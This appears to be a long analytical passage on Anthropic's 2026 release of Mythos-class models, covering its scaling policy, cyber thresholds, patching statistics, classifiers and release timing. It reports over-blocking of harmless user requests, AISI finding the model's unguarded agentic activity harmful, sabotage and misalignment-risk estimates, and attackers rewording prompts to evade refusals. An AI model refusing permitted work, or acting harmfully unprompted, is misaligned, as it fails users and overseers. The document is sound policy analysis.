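Anthropic changed the novel-weapons threshold in Version 3.3 of its policy, as it had said it probably would. That version took effect on 26 May, two days before Anthropic announced that it expected to release Mythos-class models and two weeks before it released them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the new wording. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to making novel weapons. A well-funded team must be able to use the model in place of one of a few hundred or so leading specialists, from designing the weapon to deploying it.

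The change mattered because the new model was close to the threshold. In one exercise, six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist did better than all the pairs with one. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

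However, the model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers found new, and it carried out plans even after noticing mistakes in them. In another trial, five teams used it to plan biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but "near the border". It also said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

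That sounds much like the old threshold, which covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" make novel weapons. Mythos 5 would have been much harder to clear under the April wording. Anthropic could be accused of changing the threshold just before the model reached it. In the company's defence, it had pointed out the problem in April, and the revision is stricter in one respect because it covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old version covered only far worse ones.

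But the wording probably did not decide the release. If Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's own plan was to extend its classifiers to more kinds of biology, which it did anyway. Anthropic would have fallen short of the stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which call for security that can stop well-resourced attackers, including some states. It admitted that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. But under version 3, falling short of those recommendations does not block a release.

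The other findings changed less. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the known-weapons threshold, as it had with earlier models. It found the model below the automated-research threshold. The evaluation group METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and reached a view consistent with that finding, but said a confident judgement would need more time and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic still found the sabotage risk very low, even after considering what the model might do inside rival companies and governments. The policy therefore permitted the June release too.

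### Anthropic's cyber tiers

Anthropic's written rules on cyberattacks are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP. Anthropic published it in response to a California law that requires leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it covers cyber offence among other dangers. Under this framework, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the RSP's. A cyberattack could plausibly do $1 billion in damage.

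The framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with attacks that use known techniques, but people still have to guide any large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone, invent new attacks and adapt to keep its access to a system. The tiers help determine which protections Anthropic must develop before a broad release.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 and said it matched or beat Mythos Preview in the company's cyber tests, so Mythos Preview presumably belonged in Tier 1 too. That placement is open to doubt because Mythos Preview had shown some Tier 2 abilities but not others, and so didn't fit either tier's description very well. It had found an unknown flaw in FreeBSD and written a working exploit for it without help, which goes beyond known techniques, but nobody had yet shown it carrying out a full attack on a well-defended target.

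The tier did not determine what Anthropic did in June. Anthropic wrote that although Mythos 5 was in Tier 1, its performance was so strong that "we have chosen to deploy additional mitigations". It presented Fable 5's extra cyber safeguards as its own choice, as it had presented the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that set capability thresholds. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a threshold for cyberattacks in their main policies.

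The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks. It is rated Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

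Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop development until it has worked out what those should be. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that it says so publicly and keeps some protections of its own.

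The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one capability level for cyber risk. A model reaches it if Google DeepMind expects its help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company may then make the model generally available only after a governance body has approved a safety case. This threshold leaves more room for judgement than OpenAI's because it depends on a forecast of harm rather than a list of abilities.

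### What each text would have required of Mythos Preview

If OpenAI had built Mythos Preview and followed its own framework, it would have had to rate the model at least High, because the model could find flaws and write exploits for them with little human help, which is almost exactly how the framework defines that rating. OpenAI could not then have sold the model to everyone until it had adequate safeguards. In the meantime, it could have given the model to vetted defenders, much like Project Glasswing, because its framework accepts vetting as a safeguard.

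It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have had to rate the model Critical, but the April evidence probably fell short of its demanding standard, which requires exploits "of every severity" in "many" well-protected systems. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. But the model failed to build a remote attack on Linux, and in other tests it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. If OpenAI had rated it Critical, the company would have had to stop development, which is far stricter than anything Anthropic did.

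Google DeepMind would probably also have found that the model reached its framework's cyber level, since Anthropic itself expected that a careless release could favour attackers for a time. Google DeepMind would then have needed an approved safety case. A convincing one for a general release would have been hard to write in April, because no developer had yet tested safeguards on a model this good at hacking.

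| Policy | Would Mythos Preview have crossed a cyber threshold? | Conditions for general release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.1 | It has none | A published discussion of four other risks, approved by two executives |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Probably Tier 1 | Protections suited to that tier |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High, and arguably Critical | Adequate safeguards; if Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards |
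| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably | An approved safety case |

The RSP was therefore the only one of the three companies' main policies that would have allowed an immediate general release, yet Anthropic withheld the model. But OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also give their leaders a lot of discretion. The leaders decide what counts as "adequate", and neither policy sets a minimum number of hours of testing that a safeguard must survive or a maximum number of jailbreaks. A company could have followed either policy and released a Mythos-class model in June, or perhaps sooner.

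### Did the policy fail?

One view is that a safety policy has failed if it has no bearing on the most important release decision its author has faced. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation from June, lends this some support. It would require all leading developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations, and show how they had reduced those risks. Anthropic's own main policy still had no threshold for offensive cyber operations.

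The August risk report shows that Anthropic's policy covered hacking that a model did unprompted, but not hacking that a customer might ask for. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, cyber had no chapter or rating but caused more of the changes than any other subject, including changes to the sections on monitoring, data retention and protection of the weights. The main cause was an evaluation by AISI, the British institute, of Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and with internet access. AISI reported that the models engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity. Partly because of incidents in cyber evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low.

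The defence of the policy is that Anthropic never meant it to cover everything. Version 3.1 states that the company might refrain from deploying a model in cases the policy doesn't cover, and in April it did so. Its leaders saw a danger the thresholds didn't cover and were more cautious than the rules required. A cyber threshold written a year earlier might also have been poor. Developers often measured hacking with capture-the-flag exercises, and Mythos Preview solved every exercise Anthropic gave it from one well-known set, so those exercises could no longer show whether a model was merely good at hacking or alarmingly so.

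This defence works for April but is weaker for June. The clause that let Anthropic hold the model back sets no conditions for releasing it later. If the RSP had contained a cyber threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain, in terms of that threshold, why a general release had become acceptable, and the policy would have required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve that reasoning. Anthropic published a lot about its cyber safeguards in June, but it set the standard for them itself, at about the time it met that standard. The policy gives people who don't already trust Anthropic's judgement little to check.

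Critics of version 3 had complained about this kind of latitude before Mythos Preview came out. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle was flexibility. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who was defending the new version there, had written the Carnegie Endowment paper in favour of if-then rules.

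Fixed thresholds have changed more in practice than these critics might like. Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold as its models approached it. It also revised the automated-research threshold in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If there had been a cyber threshold, Anthropic might well have revised that too, perhaps by adding a footnote in June saying that Mythos 5 did not meet the definition as the company had intended it.

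Written protections are also not always applied in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another disclosure from the August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons classifiers on chats with its contractors, although these classifiers were among the firmest commitments in its policy. Version 3 does require Anthropic to report such lapses, and the public learned of this one from a risk report.

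Thresholds have therefore been more useful for making Anthropic publish evidence than for stopping it. Because the policy has a threshold for novel weapons, anyone can read about the crop-disease exercise, see that the company found the judgement difficult and disagree with its conclusion. A similar threshold for cyberattacks would probably not have changed the April decision, since Anthropic was already doing what it would have required. It would have been more useful in the following weeks, when the company had to decide how good its safeguards needed to be and the RSP contained no standard for them.

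## April and May 2026: patching progress and safeguards tried on weaker models

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview allowed time to fix flaws and build safeguards good enough for a public release. On 16 April, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, with new safeguards against hacking. On 22 May, it published its first figures on repairs. By then, the safeguards were further along than the repairs, but neither was finished.

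### From suspected flaws to patches

Anthropic had been scanning open-source software since February. By 22 May, it had covered more than 1,000 projects, and the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity grades.

People then had to check these findings, and six outside security firms did most of this work. They reproduced each bug, graded its severity and wrote a report for the software's maintainers. The firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings. Of those, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were also of high or critical severity. Anthropic calculated that if the unchecked findings were similar, the model had already found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity in open-source code. That estimate may be somewhat too high if the firms were still getting the most severe findings first, as they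 had in April.

On the same day, the public page *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* showed a second set of figures, which covered flaws of every severity.

| Stage on 22 May | Rated high or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 |
| Real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Real, with the high or critical rating confirmed | 1,094 | |
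| Reported to maintainers | about 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

The 530 reported flaws in this table include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send findings without waiting for a check. Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings this way. The model rated 175 of them high or critical, so only about 355 of the 530 had been through human review. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

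Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the fairest measure of patching is 75 out of 530 serious flaws, or about 14%. Across all severities, it was 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. That leaves 22 patches for roughly 1,070 less serious flaws, or about 2%. Maintainers were apparently fixing the worst flaws first. But no human had checked most of the less serious reports, and some were probably false alarms.

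In April, Anthropic said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's findings. The closest comparable figure in May was 97 out of 23,019, or 0.4%. Both the number of patches and the number of findings had grown since April.

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate.

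The count of "real" flaws also includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code, so Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. But a patch doesn't always show that Mythos Preview led to the fix. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's list in June and found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one case AISLE, the startup that had challenged Anthropic's claims in April, had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it.

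### Why patching lagged

Anthropic gave two reasons why the patch count looked worse than it was. Maintainers normally get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and most of the reports were recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic missed some patches.

Anthropic also admitted that several maintainers had told it they were badly short of time, and that some had asked it to slow down. It said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and so leaves out the slowest.

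Maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports, and the median wait for a reply was about five hours, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), which describes an analysis by the security firm Tuskira. Tuskira calculated that maintainers received about 25 verified flaws a day and fixed about 1.5. Most of these flaws had not actually been verified, since 1,129 of the 1,596 reports had gone out unchecked. Unchecked reports may be even more work for maintainers, who have to determine whether each bug is real.

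Part of the delay came before maintainers were told about the flaws. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws of all severities, but Anthropic had reported only 467 of the reviewed flaws. It blamed the backlog on a lack of capacity. Others had already reported some of the confirmed flaws.

Even after a patch exists, companies usually wait for a public advisory and then test the patch to make sure it doesn't break anything, which adds further delay. Tuskira estimated that three to five months pass between a private report and a fix running on a company's machines. One flaw can also need fixing in many places. A bug in the image-processing program ImageMagick can spread to 18 or more packages that include ImageMagick's code.

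Later figures show that the early date, Anthropic's explanation for the low patch count in May, clearly wasn't the main reason for it. By late August, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May. On 2 November, Anthropic's updated dashboard showed 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Even if all 629 were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those. Some of the rest were duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic still missed some unannounced fixes. Maintainers were fixing flaws faster than in May, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch still rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

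VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) made the November figures look even worse by comparing the 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with 37,966 findings. Most of those findings were suspected flaws that nobody had checked or reported, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. VulnCheck's complaint about wasted effort is better founded, since curl's developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

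### What the partners found

Anthropic's most widely quoted figure in May was its count of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found by Project Glasswing in a month. This count is separate from the open-source one and much harder to check. Anthropic credits the total to itself and about 50 partners in one place, and to the partners alone in another. It published no breakdown, outside review or total for patches, and said it could not give details without putting users at risk.

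Cloudflare, a partner that carries a large share of web traffic, reported finding 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla, another partner, reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

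The Mozilla result matters most here because it is a count of repairs. Mozilla employs people who know Firefox's code and can ship a fix quickly, which volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time often can't do. Other large companies were also fixing more flaws. Palo Alto Networks put over five times its usual number of patches into one release, Microsoft said its monthly batches would keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that flaws which partners fix quietly in their own products never appear on Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard therefore understates what the restricted release achieved, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

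### Claude Security

Anthropic also wanted organisations outside Glasswing to start fixing their code with models they could already buy. Around the start of May it opened Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on Opus 4.7, to its Enterprise customers. Hundreds of organisations had tried an earlier version called Claude Code Security.

A customer chooses code to scan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the model follows how data moves through the program and how its parts interact, whereas many older scanners look for known patterns. The tool then rechecks each finding to rule out false alarms. It rates its confidence, explains how to reproduce the flaw and drafts patch instructions that the customer can work through in Anthropic's coding tool.

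Customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. That is over 20 times the open-source total, but Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Anthropic convincingly attributes the speed to these companies fixing their own code, without having to go through a volunteer. The result also suggests that many organisations could make real progress without Mythos Preview, as sceptics had argued in April.

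Anthropic also offered security teams, on request, the software it and its partners had built around Mythos Preview. This included a program that maps a codebase, runs copies of the model to scan different parts of it, and sorts the results.

### Opus 4.7 as a trial

Opus 4.7 was the weaker model on which Anthropic had planned to try its safeguards. Anthropic said that what it learned from the model's real-world use would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability without making the model worse at other work. The resulting model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, as Mowshowitz noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and far behind Mythos Preview.

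The classifiers closely followed the plan Anthropic had set out in April. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two kinds of blocked request: work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools. The blocked activities did not include searching for vulnerabilities, which Claude Security depended on. But the boundary between searching and the blocked work was unclear, and Anthropic advised professional vulnerability researchers to apply for an exemption.

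On 28 May Anthropic published tests of how much the classifiers blocked, along with results for its next model, Opus 4.8, which had improved classifiers. The tests included CyberGym, in which a model reproduces known flaws, and the Firefox exploit test from April.

| Test | Opus 4.7, safeguards off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on | Mythos Preview, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% | 83.1% |
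| Firefox: at least partial control | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 1.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 70.8% |

These are large effects, and the newer safeguards let through much less on CyberGym. They were less effective on a test in which the model searches open-source software for unknown flaws and tries to exploit them. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 still wrote outside a program's proper memory, an early step towards an exploit, on 4.9% of targets, compared with 18.1% without them.

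But these were standard test tasks, and the model had no reason to disguise what it was doing. The results show that the classifiers can recognise undisguised hacking. A real attacker would try to hide it. ITPro made this point when Opus 4.7 came out, warning that even when a model refuses, attackers may still reach the ability by rewording their prompts.

The trial was also limited because Opus 4.7 was hardly better at hacking than the model before it, so attackers had little reason to spend weeks breaking its safeguards. They would have far more reason to attack a Mythos-class model, so six weeks without incident on Opus 4.7 would have been only modest evidence that the same classifiers could protect a stronger model.

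### Blocked users

A public trial reveals false positives much better than missed attacks, because honest users complain when a classifier blocks them and successful attackers keep quiet. Complaints started within days. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes developers and researchers whose harmless requests were blocked by the new filter. Users filed more than 30 such complaints in April, compared with two to seven a month previously, according to AllMind's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain*. The complaints came from people doing ordinary programming and science as well as security work.

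Some of the blocked requests were plainly harmless. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that the model had refused to change a setting from true to false or to write "Hello, world!". The same prompt failed more often as the user repeated it. That looks more like a technical fault than an overly strict hacking classifier, although the error message cited Anthropic's usage policy.

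Thirty complaints among a very large number of users can't show how common the problem was. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 refused 0.31% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it tested the model without the classifiers, so that figure doesn't measure the blocks people were complaining about.

Defenders also reproduce known flaws, so a classifier that stops 99% of this work, as in the CyberGym result, will block many defenders even when it works as intended. Anthropic could loosen the classifier for everyone or find out who was making the requests.

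### The Cyber Verification Program

On the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program to check who was asking for help with dual-use work. Security professionals could apply for free to have the dual-use blocks lifted for work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. The blocks on ransomware and other plainly malicious work stayed in place for everyone.

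Anthropic promises a decision within two business days, according to a version of the programme's help page from the summer. Members have to let Anthropic keep records of their traffic. The programme did not cover customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Approval applied to only one account, so a user approved at work could still run into blocks on a personal account.

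The exemption didn't work for some early members. AllMind mentions approved users whose API requests were still blocked by the filter, apparently because their approval had not been applied to the API. Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes turn away eligible people and that approved users might still be blocked.

These were minor early problems, and finding them on Opus 4.7 was useful. The programme let Anthropic vet many more people than the roughly 50 Glasswing partners, though it unlocked only Opus and Sonnet models at first. Anthropic extended it to Mythos models in October, with three levels of access.

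### What had eased by late May

The lack of safeguards was the April concern that had eased most. Anthropic now had classifiers running on a public model, a better version ready for the next one, and a way to exempt defenders. It still had no evidence from Opus 4.7 that the classifiers would stop skilled attackers who badly wanted the capabilities they blocked. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview, and on 28 May it said it expected to release such models within weeks.

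Large companies were finding and fixing bugs much faster than before, which somewhat reduced the danger from unknown flaws in their software. The danger had barely eased for open-source software, whose maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws, about 2% of the nearly 3,900 that Anthropic estimated it had found.

Attackers' ability to turn patches into exploits was at least as much of a concern as in April. Companies were installing patches months after the first report, so the faster developers released fixes, the more patches attackers had to work from before companies installed them.

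At 1.5 repairs a day, maintainers would need about seven years to fix 3,900 flaws, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon. It could not realistically wait for the repairs to finish before releasing a Mythos-class model, so the case for a June release had to depend mainly on the safeguards.

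## 22 May to 2 June 2026: the release plan and the reasons given

In April, Anthropic had made any wider release of Mythos-class models conditional on new safeguards, without setting a date. In late May it gave a rough date. It also described the state of the safeguards three times in twelve days, and the descriptions are hard to reconcile.

### The three statements

On 22 May, in the update that gave the patching figures, Anthropic said the public still couldn't use a Mythos-class model because no company had safeguards that would stop people misusing one. On 28 May it released Claude Opus 4.8, which it called a "modest but tangible improvement" on Opus 4.7. It ended that announcement by promising something stronger within weeks. Anthropic returned to the subject on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which was mainly about giving Mythos Preview to more organisations. A week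 later it released Claude Fable 5.

| Date | The safeguards | The release |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | "no company—including Anthropic—has developed safeguards strong enough" | "in the near future, once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need" |
| 28 May | "swift progress on developing these safeguards" | "to all our customers in the coming weeks" |
| 2 June | safeguards that "we (and, to our knowledge, all other AI developers) have yet to develop" | "as quickly as we can" |
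| 9 June | "now robust enough for a general release" | Fable 5 goes on sale |

Most of the press coverage followed the 28 May statement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* reported that a Mythos-class model would follow once there were stronger safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had previously called the technology too dangerous for the general public.

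### Are they consistent?

The statements of 22 and 28 May are compatible. The safeguards were unfinished on both dates, and on 28 May Anthropic thought it would finish them soon. The 2 June statement doesn't contradict the 28 May one either, since Anthropic could expect to finish the safeguards in a few weeks without having finished them yet.

On Tuesday 2 June, as far as Anthropic knew, no AI developer had good enough safeguards. But only a week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had them and described them as the product of "the past few months" of work.

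Part of the explanation is that, in the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, as it disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). This makes "swift progress" easier to believe, but extra staff can't explain how Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to having tested ones in seven days.

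More probably, the safeguards were largely built by 2 June and Anthropic was still testing them. By 9 June outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the weaknesses they find. Fitting that into one week would have taken 25 people working full time. Customers had also tried the model before launch, including the payments company Stripe, which had used it on a very large codebase. If this is right, "yet to develop" on 2 June meant something like "not yet finished and tested". That wording is defensible, but it was a poor guide for planning, because a security team that read only the 2 June post would hardly have expected a public release a week later.

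Anthropic may also have settled for less than it described on 2 June. It wrote that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, stopping attackers without obstructing honest users, and called this "a major challenge". The safeguards it released a week later were strong, by its account, but not precise. Anthropic admitted that they were "stricter than would be ideal" and said it had tuned them cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly". A developer willing to block many harmless requests can be ready much sooner. This probably explains a good part of the speed of the release, though not all of it, because on 2 June Anthropic said it lacked "highly robust" safeguards as well as precise ones.

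A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic lowered its standard. In April the safeguards had to block the model's "most dangerous outputs". On 2 June they had to "prevent the model's cyber capabilities from being misused", which is much harder. On 9 June Anthropic's aim was only to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch in time. No developer could prevent all misuse, and Anthropic surely didn't mean the 2 June wording that strictly. But without a published standard, nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic strengthened the safeguards that week or lowered the standard to fit them.

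### Project Glasswing's new members

Anthropic's main announcement on 2 June was that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Others maintained software that many organisations, including governments, rely on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

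Anthropic had already planned in late April to add about 70 organisations, but the Trump administration objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. The June expansion was twice as large, and Anthropic said it followed several weeks of close work with the government, its existing partners and the security industry. It didn't mention the earlier objection or explain how the two sides had resolved it.

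The delay mattered because Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. The original partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Anthropic released Fable 5. The new partners had a week at most, and less if the security checks took time. They still had a head start over the unguarded models that Anthropic expected from other companies, and for a water or power company that was probably more important than a head start over Fable 5.

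Anthropic also wanted to shift its help from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them, where work had backed up. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before shipping it. Anthropic said it was discussing with other organisations how it might greatly increase the reviewing and patching of open-source flaws.

### Anthropic's reasons

Between 22 May and 9 June, Anthropic gave four reasons relevant to a general release, though it never set them out together: the safeguards were nearly ready, other companies would soon have similar models, far more defenders needed access than Glasswing could reach, and the models had many uses besides security.

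Anthropic could have given almost the same reasons about competitors, defenders and wider benefits in April, and to some extent it did. They support releasing a Mythos-class model at some point. Only the progress on safeguards was new, so it must explain most of why the release came in June rather than, say, October.

#### The safeguards were nearly ready

This was Anthropic's official explanation for the timing. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, as saying that the company was releasing Fable 5 now "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". On 9 June, Anthropic also published test results to support this reason, so unlike the other reasons, it has evidence that outsiders can at least examine.

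But Anthropic had a lot of control over when the safeguards would be ready. It chose to take people off other work and to accept more false positives than it wanted. In June it said its priority had been to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It could have left its staff where they were and spent the summer making the classifiers more precise. The safeguards' readiness made a June release possible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic was so eager for one.

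#### Other companies would catch up

On 22 May Anthropic said that many companies would "soon" have models as capable as Mythos Preview. On 2 June it said this would happen within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that some of those companies might release their models without safeguards. Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the range. It is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in April, since the leading developer tends to reach a given level well before "many" companies do.

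Anthropic used this forecast mainly to argue that defenders had to prepare quickly, and it supports that argument well. It is weaker support for a general release. If rivals catch up within a year, keeping a Mythos-class model from the public protects people for a year at most, and the benefit shrinks every month. That is a reason to release the model eventually, but not a strong reason to release it in June. Someone who believed the forecast could reasonably have waited until the autumn, because Anthropic's restraint did the most good while no rival had a comparable model and criminals could get these abilities only through Anthropic. Those were also the months when overworked maintainers most needed time.

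The same forecast supports a better argument, though Anthropic did not make it in these announcements. If a careful company releases first and shows that strong safeguards can work on a public model, rivals that release theirs without safeguards will look bad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often argues along these lines. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said that trustworthy companies should make the others have to adopt the same standards. For that to work, the careful company has to release before its rivals, which is some reason to hurry, but it also needs enough time to set a good example.

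#### Defenders needed access

Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion, so it would have had to grow roughly a thousandfold, which Anthropic could not do by picking partners one at a time.

This argument hardly supports the general release that took place, though it sounds like the strongest case for one. The classifiers on Fable 5 blocked security work, including searches for vulnerabilities, and handed those requests to Opus 4.8. A maintainer who wanted to scan a project for flaws therefore got an answer from the same model on 10 June as on 8 June. By Anthropic's own account, the hundreds of thousands needed the ability that these classifiers blocked. Fable 5 might still help programmers write code with fewer mistakes, which has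 some value.

Larger-scale vetting fits the need much better. On 2 June Anthropic said it planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. It moved more slowly on this than on the public release. Axios reported on 9 June that Anthropic was working on a standard way for vetted users to apply for Mythos 5 but, according to Penn, had no clear timeline. If helping defenders had been the main reason for acting in June, one would expect the vetted route to have opened first.

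#### The models had other uses

Anthropic had mentioned the "myriad other benefits" of Mythos-class models in April, and on 9 June it gave examples. It said Stripe had reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's protein designers said the model sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from the Mythos-class model about 80% of the time.

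These results come from Anthropic and its customers, and a company launching a product picks its best examples. Even so, they make it plausible that delaying general release withheld real benefits, since nearly all of Anthropic's customers wanted the model for something other than hacking. But the public release in June mainly offered better help with programming and office work, and left out some of the most impressive benefits. At launch, Fable 5 also passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, and the drug-design results came from the restricted version, Mythos 5.

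That is still a substantial benefit, and the one that best fits the model Anthropic actually released. It is also hard to separate from Anthropic's commercial interest, because its customers pay for programming and office work.

### Investors and the stock market

On 28 May, the day it announced the release plan, Anthropic also announced that investors had put in $65 billion, valuing the company at $965 billion. It then confidentially sent US regulators a draft of the documents it would need to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 1 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), the listing could come as soon as the autumn. Fable 5 went on sale eight days after the filing.

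*Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to $965 billion. Its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had risen from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May.

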